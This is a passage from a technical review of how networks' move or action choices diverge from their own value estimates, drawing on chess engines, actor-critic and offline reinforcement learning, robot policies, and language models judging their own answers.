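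The Bellman check can pass on average and still fail badly on a particular position. In the rook puzzle, the sacrifice alone should contribute 12.1% × 97.9%, or about 12 percentage points, to the win probability, but the value head gives the position only 4.5% in total. In another of the researchers' examples, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. The policy gives this move a probability of 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%, and the value head rates the position after the sacrifice as a 99.3% win. The weighted average is therefore about 36%, but the value head's direct estimate for the original position is 8.3%. These two puzzles were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

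The direct reading of 21.6% is also too low. The value head learns from games in which both sides use search, and search solves almost all of these puzzles, so an accurate forecast of such a game should be much closer to a win. The policy and the evaluator therefore seem to share an error at the puzzle position.

### Did the network have the solution?

The value head doesn't rate the puzzle as won, so it isn't evidence that the network had found the solution. The intermediate readouts are some evidence, but with 14 earlier layers to check, one could rank the right move first by luck or through a crude preference for checks and captures.

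Sandmann and colleagues addressed this by repeating tests from *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*. In that 2024 paper, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that Leela's network represents future moves without any external search. In a typical puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues found that activations on the square where this third move would land strongly affect the probability the network gives to the correct first move. They also found that some attention heads, which move information between squares, carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.

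The forgotten puzzles gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. One test cut only the connection between the two squares in one attention head. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead seemed to be present and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. After the cut, the correct move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of them. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had that effect in only 9.8%.

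This is good evidence that look-ahead contributes to some of the forgotten solutions. The 29.9% is a lower bound because the information can travel by other routes, and cutting a second connection raised the figure to 44.4%. For the rest, a simpler rule of thumb may have ranked the right move highest.

### Why does the final output drop it?

One possible explanation is that the training targets favored the wrong move. The policy head learns to copy search, so if search avoided these sacrifices, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, with the original training settings, and looked at the visit counts that the policy head would have had to learn.

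On average, search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, so the training target was right. The researchers think these exact positions probably never came up in training, and that the network followed a pattern that works in ordinary positions.

Layer 13's policy is closer to the training target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Both figures partly reflect how the researchers selected the two sets, since the final policy ranks a wrong move first in every forgotten puzzle. Removing the last layer's contribution would still be a poor fix because that layer adds so much to playing strength.

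The researchers think the habit is a preference for safe play. They took measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older engine with a hand-written evaluation, and calculated how much each layer's favoured moves would change those measures. Early and middle layers tend to favour attacking moves, while later layers favour moves that do more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

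To test whether this preference causes the failures, they changed it directly. They averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games to find the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, using the same push for every position. They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the forgotten puzzles outside that set. With the push, the network solved 71.7% of them.

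This shows that shifting the network's preferences can recover most of the lost solutions. It's weaker evidence that safe play specifically caused the losses. With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than restore earlier solutions. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so becoming more aggressive would by itself help the network solve more of them. Overall, the shift gained 519 puzzles and lost 129, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%.

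Two other results favour the researchers' explanation. Random pushes helped much less. When they pushed at layer 2 instead, the intermediate readouts of the recovered puzzles hardly changed, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared at the last layer. We'd expect this if the push weakened a late override rather than helping the network find better moves. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran these causal tests on only one.

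### Right moves with wrong values

In 2023, Grupen and colleagues reported mostly the opposite problem, where the network chose the right move but its value was wrong. They trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could compare each value with the true result under perfect play.

Value error here is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the true result. It can reach 4 when the network predicts a loss with certainty in a won position. In tic-tac-toe, it averaged 1.44 in positions that rarely or never appeared in training.

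The proposed fix, VISA-VIS, has two parts. With value-informed selection (VIS), the program chooses some self-play moves by search as usual and samples the rest from π_v, the value-based policy in the KL measure. Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA) uses the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, while swapping the two sides' pieces reverses the result. It generates these variants for each position and adds the one whose value differs most from the original's to the training data.

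In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS halved the average KL divergence between the policy and the values, and cut the error in rarely visited positions to 0.64. The other two games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers went looking for difficult ones. They made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself using its least probable move every time, then kept the endgame positions where the value error was above 1. The results on those positions were:

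| Game | Positions | KL, AlphaZero | KL, VISA-VIS | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

AlphaZero's value errors in this table are high because the researchers kept only positions where it had made a large error, so the table doesn't show how often AlphaZero misjudges positions in normal play. The selection may also make the fix look more effective than it is, because a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start, might also do better on positions chosen for the first one's mistakes. This is less of a worry in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero networks all made large errors on the selected positions. After the fix, the average error in both games was still above the cut-off of 1.

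It's also unclear why the method works. Grupen and colleagues suggest that VIS makes the two outputs agree because either one might choose the next move. But the loss has no term for agreement. A simpler explanation is that VIS takes the program into positions that search would have avoided, and the value head learns from them. The softmax behind π_v is so flat that many of its moves are close to random, which would add a lot of variety. A flatter policy could also lower the KL divergence without making the policy and the values agree on more moves.

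The Leela and AlphaZero studies suggest opposite conclusions, largely because they chose their positions differently. Sandmann and colleagues started from wrong moves and found that the values one step later were usually right, while Grupen and colleagues, for the two larger games, started from wrong values. Neither approach can show which kind of conflict is more common in play.

### Endgames with known answers

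Testing engines on chess endgames avoids some of this selection problem. Tablebases give the result under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so researchers can test an engine on all positions of a given type. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela this way on nine types of three- and four-piece endgame. They kept the positions where the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million, and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

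They compared a strong network with an early one from the same training run. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis with the same main title, gives the counts for larger searches. Added up over the nine endgames, the mistakes are:

| Simulations per move | Early network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 2,062,448 | 47,586 |
| 400 | 171,949 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

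The strong network's policy is wrong in about 0.23% of positions, and a search of 400 simulations removes at least 98% of those mistakes. But in a few positions, search replaces the policy's correct move with a wrong one. Based on the totals, this happened with the strong network in at most 714 positions at 400 simulations and at most 89 at 1,600.

Haque and colleagues examined four positions closely. In each, the side to move can win, but the wrong move shown in the table only draws. The number in brackets is the value head's rating of the position after the move.

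| Policy's choice | Competing move | Which wins? | What search plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qa1 (0.007) | Qg1 (0.348) | Qg1 | Qg1, after a few simulations |
| Kc3 (0.914) | Kd3 (0.850) | Kd3 | Kc3, until about 12,000 simulations |
| Kb5 (0.271) | Kd6 (0.283) | Kb5 | Kd6 at 400 simulations, then Kb5 |
| d4 (0.105) | Kb3 (0.146) | d4 | Kb3 up to 1,600 simulations, d4 from 2,700 |

In the first position, the policy is wrong and the value head ranks the two moves correctly, as in the forgotten puzzles. In the second, the policy and value head favour the same drawing move, so they don't disagree. In the last two, the policy is right and the value head ranks the moves incorrectly. A monitor that flagged every disagreement would catch the first mistake, miss the second and raise two false alarms.

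The size of the disagreement would have helped tell the first position, where the ratings differ by 0.34, from the two false alarms, where they differ by only 0.01 and 0.04. But four positions that researchers picked because they were interesting aren't enough to set a threshold. Haque and colleagues state that the policy and value heads don't always agree, but the counts cover only wrong moves, and they left a full comparison of the two heads' accuracy for future work.

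Later results suggest that the error rate depends heavily on the network and the type of endgame. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested another Leela setup on endgames with three to five pieces. Its policy made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. The rates rose to about 3.4% and 3.6% when White had a bishop and knight against a pawn. A search of 400 positions again removed many of the mistakes in the four endgames where they tried it.

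### How search settles the conflict and hides it

Search next explores the move with the highest sum of its average value, Q, and a bonus, U, that depends on the policy. In the position with Qa1 and Qg1, the policy slightly prefers the wrong move, Qa1, by 0.1065 to 0.0974. Suppose search has tried only these two moves, once each, and the constant c in the bonus is 2. The policy then gives Qa1 an advantage of about 0.013, while the difference in value gives Qg1 an advantage of 0.341. Search therefore spends its next simulations on Qg1, and the engine eventually plays it.

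The policy matters more when it gives the right move a very low probability, because search may then take a long time to try that move. After that, the rating of the resulting position largely determines whether search keeps exploring the move, which is why search recovers most forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found 49 forgotten puzzles in which the self-play search still failed to put the solution first. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the solution as lost, so search stopped exploring it.

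Wrong values mislead small searches for the same reason. After a few simulations, Q is mostly an average of the value head's own estimates. Deeper searches reach positions that the value head rates more accurately, or the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. In the position where d4 wins, d4's average value jumps at about 2,200 simulations, when the search is deep enough to confirm the win.

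Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search the engine needs to solve the forgotten puzzles in normal play. They ran it with its default settings and different limits on how many positions it could search. They then repeated the test with the policy taken from layer 13 and the value head unchanged.

| Search limit (positions) | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
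|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0.0% is true by definition, because with a limit of one position the engine plays the policy's top move, and these are the puzzles where that move is wrong. At 800 positions, the engine would play the right move almost every time, and someone watching the games could not tell that the policy had preferred another one. The only visible downside would be the extra computation.

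To find the conflict, a researcher has to record the policy's probabilities before the search starts and the value head's rating after each legal move. The final visit counts aren't enough, because they look much the same whether the policy gave the winning move a high probability or search corrected a low one. Search also hides value errors, as it did in tic-tac-toe. Grupen and colleagues suspect that hidden conflicts like these help explain how adversarial opponents beat strong Go programs, but they didn't test one.

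## Why do agents depart from their critics?

In a game engine, search uses the value head to choose every move. An actor-critic agent usually acts without search, so its critic influences its actions only through training. When a trained agent departs from its critic, training may not have fully adjusted the actor to match the critic's ratings, or the agent may be in a situation that training never covered.

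### How a critic trains an actor

A critic trains an actor through the advantage, which compares one action with what the agent usually gets from the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by the policy's probability for each action. One round of training has four steps:

1. The actor picks action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
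2. The critic rates both states, and the algorithm estimates the advantage as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor.
3. If the estimate is positive, the algorithm raises the actor's probability for a in that state. If it is negative, the algorithm lowers it.
4. The algorithm moves the critic's V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

The estimate in step 2 needs only V, so the agent doesn't have to learn Q as well. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), using the advantage also makes the actor's updates much less noisy and its learning more stable.

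Suppose a robot can open only one of two boxes in a room. The left box is worth 2 and the right box is worth 10. The robot currently opens the right one 30% of the time, so the value of the room is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. The advantage of the right box is 10 − 4.4 = 5.6, and that of the left is 2 − 4.4 = −2.4. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the two advantages average to zero, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this holds for any policy. An agent that still mixes better and worse actions must therefore sometimes take one with a negative advantage.

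The table shows three updates to the robot's policy, which is a softmax (a common type), with a gradient step of size 0.1. The critic's values are exactly right throughout.

| Updates | Probability of right box | Value of the room | Advantage of right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The right box is always worth 8 more than the left, but the actor remains more likely to choose the left box until the third update. Before that update, its most likely action has an action regret of 8 only because the actor learns in small steps.

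### The policy improvement theorem

The policy improvement theorem explains why moving towards the critic's ratings should help. Take the current policy π and an alternative π′. If

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s,

then π′ collects at least as much expected reward as π from every state. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that π′ is strictly better if the inequality is strict in any state. The policy that always takes the action with the highest Q meets the condition, and it is an improvement unless π is already optimal. With exact values, then, some disagreement must remain for as long as the policy can still improve.

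The Q values in the theorem assume that the agent follows its current policy after the first action, so even a perfectly accurate critic can rank the best action too low. Suppose the robot starts in a corridor, where it can stop and collect 5.5 or enter the room. If it opens the right box only 30% of the time, entering is worth 4.4, so an accurate critic rates stopping higher. But the best plan is to enter and open the right box, which gives 10.

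Acting on the critic's ratings still leads to this plan, but it takes two rounds. In the first, the improved policy stops in the corridor but would open the right box if it were in the room. That makes entering worth 10, so in the second round the policy switches to entering. A robot that had kept entering throughout would have shown a regret of 1.1 in the corridor, even though entering was the right first step. With the gradual updates in the table, the value of the room passes 5.5 after the second update, and the critic's ranking reverses although the boxes have not changed.

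Real critics only estimate these values, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular algorithms therefore limit how far each update can move the policy. One common rule sets an action's new probability proportional to π(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η). In the room with two boxes, one update raises the probability of the right box from 0.30 to 0.49 when η is 10, and to above 0.99 when η is 1.

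Oren and colleagues derive a rule that also accounts for the critic's uncertainty. It multiplies each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is how much true advantages are expected to vary. If the two are equal, the rule halves the estimate. This rule and practical approximations to it improved overall performance in experiments that included chess, 9×9 Go and simulated robot control. Some departure from the critic is therefore deliberate and can improve the agent. But the derivation assumes that the critic's errors average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a critic that consistently overrates unfamiliar actions.

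### The CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent had finished training when it departed from its critic, so small learning steps probably don't explain the departure. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO on levels where the coin, which gave a reward of 10, was always beside the end wall. So the agent could succeed in training by heading for the coin, heading for the wall, or just moving right.

The finding that the critic assigned value to the end of the level and not to the coin is based on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's output, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin.

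Because the agent could pass through the wall, the test could distinguish moving right from heading for the wall. The agent went through in all 114 cases. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower after it went through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. They suggest that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

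CoinRun isn't an example of an agent departing from its critic, because the critic was wrong too. The agent missed the coin far less often when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

It's also debatable whether an actor consistent with its critic would stay at the wall or come back to it, as Langosco and colleagues argue. A PPO critic outputs V(s), a forecast of the reward that the current policy will collect. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts this kind of critic with one that estimates Q, which has to rate specific candidate actions. In training, an agent next to the wall was about to touch the coin, so a high forecast there was correct. But that forecast was for an agent that kept moving right, and it didn't imply that standing still would earn any reward.

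The step through the wall still conflicts with the actor's own training rule, because it earns no reward and leads to a state with a lower value. If the value fell from 9 to 6, for example, the estimated advantage would be about −3, and an update would make the actor less likely to repeat the step. Standing still would have an estimated advantage close to zero. The walls were solid in training, so the actor never received this signal. The actor and critic may have been consistent in the levels they trained on and disagree only about a step that was impossible there.

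### Learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. The algorithm fits a value function (the critic) to the record and then turns it into a policy, a step called policy extraction. If this step works badly, the agent can act poorly even with a good critic.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested how much this step matters. They trained the value function first and extracted the policy afterwards, so that the policy couldn't affect the values. They also varied the amount of data for each stage separately. The study covered eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs, with three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy:

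- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies actions from the dataset and gives each one a weight of exp(α(Q − V)), where α sets how strongly the advantage counts.
- DDPG+BC moves the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q, with a penalty for straying from the dataset.
- SfBC trains a policy to copy the dataset, samples several actions from it, and takes the one with the highest Q.

The table gives some scores for policies extracted from values learned with one method, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Each environment has its own scale.

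| Environment | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Simulated cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm, from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

For the walker, changing only the extraction method nearly doubled the score. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value-learning method. The extraction method generally mattered more than how the values were learned, with the large ant maze as the main exception.

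AWR makes limited use of the critic by design. Its weights are always positive, so it can raise the probability of every action in the dataset, including bad ones. It also can't move beyond the range of actions in the dataset. If the weights differ a lot, a few examples dominate the training. A weight of e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as a weight of e². Park and colleagues found that such uneven weights led to severe overfitting on a small dataset.

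They also found that policies often fail in states the dataset doesn't cover. On six tasks, they let agents continue training with new trials and compared the agents' actions with an expert policy's. In many tasks, the error on states from the dataset stayed flat, while the error on states the agent visited fell. The error on visited states was the best predictor of performance.

The critic can help in these unfamiliar states. The researchers left both networks unchanged and adjusted each action at run time with a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a), which moves the action in the direction that raises Q fastest. Across eight tasks, this often did better than the ordinary IQL agent, so the critic contained useful information that the actor had not learned. These are average results, so they don't show how often the critic was right about individual actions.

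### Separating proposals from selection

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline actor shouldn't learn from the critic at all. Training on the critic's ratings can push the actor towards actions that are missing from the data. The critic may overrate these actions, and offline training has no new trials to correct the error. In a simulated soccer task, they marked out a region that should contain 95% of the actions of an actor that only copies the data. Such an actor's actions fell outside the region 6.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% and 16.8% for two actors that also learned from a critic.

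Their alternative is close to SfBC. A frozen copying actor proposes N actions, and a separately trained critic selects the one it rates highest. Across 30 simulated tasks, an ordinary actor-critic agent with IQL values succeeded 47.89% of the time on average, compared with 68.49% for the version that separates proposing from selecting and about 14% for copying alone.

In one environment, a set of puzzles, Lin and colleagues also let the critic select among proposals from the actor it had helped to train. The success rates were:

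| Candidates (N) | Actor trained with the critic | Actor that only copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 66.2% | 76.4% |

The middle column is strong evidence that the actor was not using what its critic had learned. Success doubled with just two candidates, even though the actor was the same and could already have taken either action. The case for training the actor and critic separately is weaker, because the best results, 78.2% and 71.6%, differ by less than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 7.7 and 10.6 points.

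More candidates also give the critic more chances to make a mistake. On a task of moving two cubes, the success rate with the copying actor and an IQL critic rose from 5.3% with one candidate to 77.1% with four, then fell to 62.4% with 32. Choosing at random among 32 candidates gave only 6.7%, so the gain came from the critic's ratings. Lin and colleagues think larger samples contain more unusual actions, which the critic often overrates.

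Part of the problem is maximisation bias, the tendency for the highest of several noisy ratings to be too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 1.0 among four candidates and 2.1 among 32. This doesn't fully explain the fall in success, because extra candidates would usually still help a little if the critic's errors were equally large for every action. The fall suggests that the critic makes especially large errors in favour of some bad actions.

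The overall figure of 68.49% is probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best N for each task, based on average results over five training runs. In four of the 30 tasks, the best N was 1, so the critic's ratings gave no benefit there.

### Re-ranking in robots

Robotics researchers have used the same approach to improve large policies without retraining them. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. These models mostly learn by copying human demonstrations, so they have no critic of their own.

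Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, were among the first to try this on real robots. They trained one value function on existing robot data and used it to re-rank the proposals of five different policies. Re-ranking improved all five across 12 real and simulated tasks, with a reported 82% improvement on the real ones. The researchers mainly wanted to fix imprecise movements, such as gripping an object badly or letting go of it too early.

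Later systems report these success rates on real robots:

| System | Tasks | Policy alone | With value guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Planning | Stacking cups | 40% | 65% |
| Q-Planning | Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% |
| DIVER | Four tasks with one arm | 58.3% | 71.9% |
| Guided Action Flow | Six tasks | 60.0% | 82.5% |

*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-Planning, which averages the policy's proposals, giving more weight to those with a higher Q, instead of picking one. After five rounds of practice, each with 20 attempts per task, success rose to 90% on the cups and 80% on the wallet. The researchers updated only the value function, which learned from failures as well as successes. Retraining the policy on its successful attempts alone reached 55% and 30%.

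Q-Planning's results also depend on where the candidates come from. On a simulated benchmark, the policy alone succeeded 90.0% of the time, and weighting its own proposals raised this to 93.0%. When the researchers instead made candidates by adding jagged random noise to the policy's action, success was 89.5%. They think the value function overrated some of these unfamiliar movements. The test had only 200 attempts, so 89.5% is one success fewer than the policy alone. Giridhar and colleagues also note that if the system uses only the policy's own proposals, it can't learn a behaviour that the policy never proposes.

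*Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses a small critic to steer each movement while the policy generates it, so its gain doesn't come from re-ranking finished proposals.

The value functions in these systems are separate, added networks, so their success doesn't show that the policy already contained the information. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its verifier is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations for each proposed action, much like a probe. It learned from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures, with extra weight on moments when the policy's proposals differed most. On the real arm, choosing among 16 proposals with the verifier led to success in 69 of 96 attempts, compared with 56 for the policy alone.

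On a simulated kitchen benchmark, one policy succeeded 43.1% of the time with a single proposal, 44.1% when one of 16 proposals was chosen at random, and 54.7% when the verifier chose. A version of the verifier that used the camera image and the raw movement instead of the policy's activations reached 50.2%, and adding the image to the activations gave no benefit. The activations therefore contained information about which of the policy's proposals were likely to succeed, although the verifier needed labelled outcomes to learn to extract it. In a separate benchmark of long tasks, success kept rising as the number of proposals increased to 32, so choosing from more proposals doesn't always cause the losses that Lin and colleagues found.

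## Can language models recognise their own mistakes?

Language models can recognise some of their own mistakes, but they also approve many wrong answers. How well they do depends largely on the task. A model judges an answer much better when it can do a short calculation to check it than when it has to rely on the memory or reasoning that produced it. On some questions, a probe on the model's activations ranks the candidate answers better than the model does when asked about them.

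### Why checking can be easier

One task in Li and colleagues' 2023 tests is a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The model gets the equation 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and has to change one number on the left so that the total becomes 52. (Replacing the 4 with a 1 works.) To solve it, the model has to work out which number to change and what to change it to, but to check a proposed solution, it only has to multiply and add. Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, solved 44.1% of these puzzles but judged proposed solutions correctly 97.0% of the time.

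Trivia questions offer no such shortcut. To check whether Bruce Willis's real first name is "Walter", a model without a reference work can only consult its own memory, which is also where its answers come from. On trivia, Alpaca-30B was right 66.3% of the time as a generator and 65.4% as a verifier, even though the verifier only had to choose between two options.

Davidson and colleagues call the difference in the number puzzle a computational gap. They connect it to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They also expect a gap for facts, because a verifier makes a single choice between "true" and "false", while a generator has to produce the whole answer piece by piece. Similarly, people can recognise names they can't recall. Models may also rate a stronger model's writing above their own without being able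 to match it, but this gap is hard to measure because there is no objective standard for writing.

### How often do models approve their own answers?

In June 2023, Li and colleagues ran their consistency test, which has a baseline of about 50%. GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1% over five tasks, and GPT-4 averaged 75.8%. Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9% over six.

| Model | Arithmetic | Number puzzle | Conflicting instructions | Trivia | Rewriting in a style |
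|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 66.0% | 79.6% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 62.0% | 52.0% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 79.9% | 74.6% |

A model can be highly consistent and still fail to notice many of its mistakes. On trivia, Alpaca-30B preferred its own answer to a misleading alternative 79.9% of the time, but its answers were right only 66.3% of the time. It must have approved a wrong answer on at least 13.6% of the questions, or about 40% of the ones it got wrong. The true share may be a little lower, because exact-match scoring may have missed some correct answers. Answers in consistent pairs still scored 10% higher than those in inconsistent pairs, so agreement was some evidence of a better answer.

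Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent. They collected its generator and verifier responses, kept only the consistent pairs, and fine-tuned the model on both responses in each pair. After three rounds, average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting figure is higher than 59.9% mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks.) Training on all the pairs instead left consistency at 63.4%.

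The method made both the generator and the verifier more accurate on average, without using labelled answers. On the number puzzle, though, the generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% after one round and then fell to 47.5% after the third, while consistency kept climbing to 97.0%. This may be because the verifier was prompted to check only whether the sum was right, not whether the generator had changed just one number. Later methods such as RankAlign train the generator and verifier to agree on rankings of answers instead of single verdicts.

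### Why self-correction can backfire

If a model can recognise a mistake, it should be able to improve its answer when asked to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by prompting a model to answer, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review, without any outside feedback.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
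|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. This procedure can't lower the score, because the model revises only wrong answers, and on a multiple-choice test a second guess will sometimes be right by chance.

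Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge their own reasoning. Their results support the slightly weaker claim that the models' judgment wasn't good enough to improve on their first answers, though it may have been better than chance. A model that is usually right has far more right answers to spoil than mistakes to fix, so even a fairly accurate review can lower its score. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics questions right at the first attempt. If a review had fixed all nine mistakes but spoiled 5% of the right answers, the score would still have dropped slightly.

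Llama-2's mathematics score after one review also depended on the wording of the review prompt, ranging from 43.5% to 58.0% across three versions. Having several copies of a model debate each other didn't solve the problem either. On the same kind of mathematics questions, a debate that used six responses scored 83.2%, while a majority vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%.

### Stronger models and harder questions

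*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. Each model answered the questions and then judged the other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. As models became more capable, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly and judged about 65% of the answers correctly.

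The 65% accuracy is lower than the 87% a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. That baseline comes from the published figures for the researchers' stricter judges, which imply that only 13% of the answers in the test were right. The main stricter pipeline asks what question the answer would fit, then checks its facts and logic, then its overall correctness, and rejects the answer if any stage fails.

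| Judge | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, pipeline | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

None of these judges reaches 87%, but the best one is still useful for some purposes. An answer it accepts is about three times as likely to be right as one picked at random, but the judge also rejects three quarters of the right answers.

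Models that are better at answering questions aren't always better at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged answers more accurately with a simple prompt. With the pipeline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 73.2% of answers correctly and o3-mini only 34.4%, although o3-mini was better at answering the questions. Much of that difference comes from strictness, because Claude accepted only 16% of the right answers and o3-mini accepted 94%.

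Nie and colleagues built these judges for a much harder checking task, screening model answers to Stack Exchange questions that nobody had answered. Answers to 144 of the 500 questions passed the o3 pipeline. When the researchers reported their results, people had checked 91 of these and found only 10 correct. The wrong answers often cited nonexistent references, which the pipeline had failed to detect.

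### Facts that models recognise but can't produce

In 2026, Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap for facts arises. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

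The researchers also replaced some of the answers with new ones and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answers, but when used as verifiers they accepted both the new answers and the old ones. The training data had included no statement that the old answers were now wrong. A verifier like this would not flag an out-of-date answer.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, showed similar patterns. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Some of the gap between 50% and 84% comes from the format, because a true-or-false guess is right half the time, while a guessed score is almost never right. A model that knew half the scores and guessed on the rest would judge 75% of them correctly. The remaining 9 points may come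 from partial knowledge, such as remembering who won, but each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

More reasoning didn't close the gap. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but made Gemini 3 less likely to accept statements overall. The gap was wider in smaller models. The smallest version of GPT 5.4 usually declined to give answers about obscure facts, which was sensible because it was rarely right, but it was less cautious when asked to verify them.

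### Reading correctness from activations

A model's stated assessment of its own answer may leave out information present in its activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They probed the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier work usually probed those at the end of the response.

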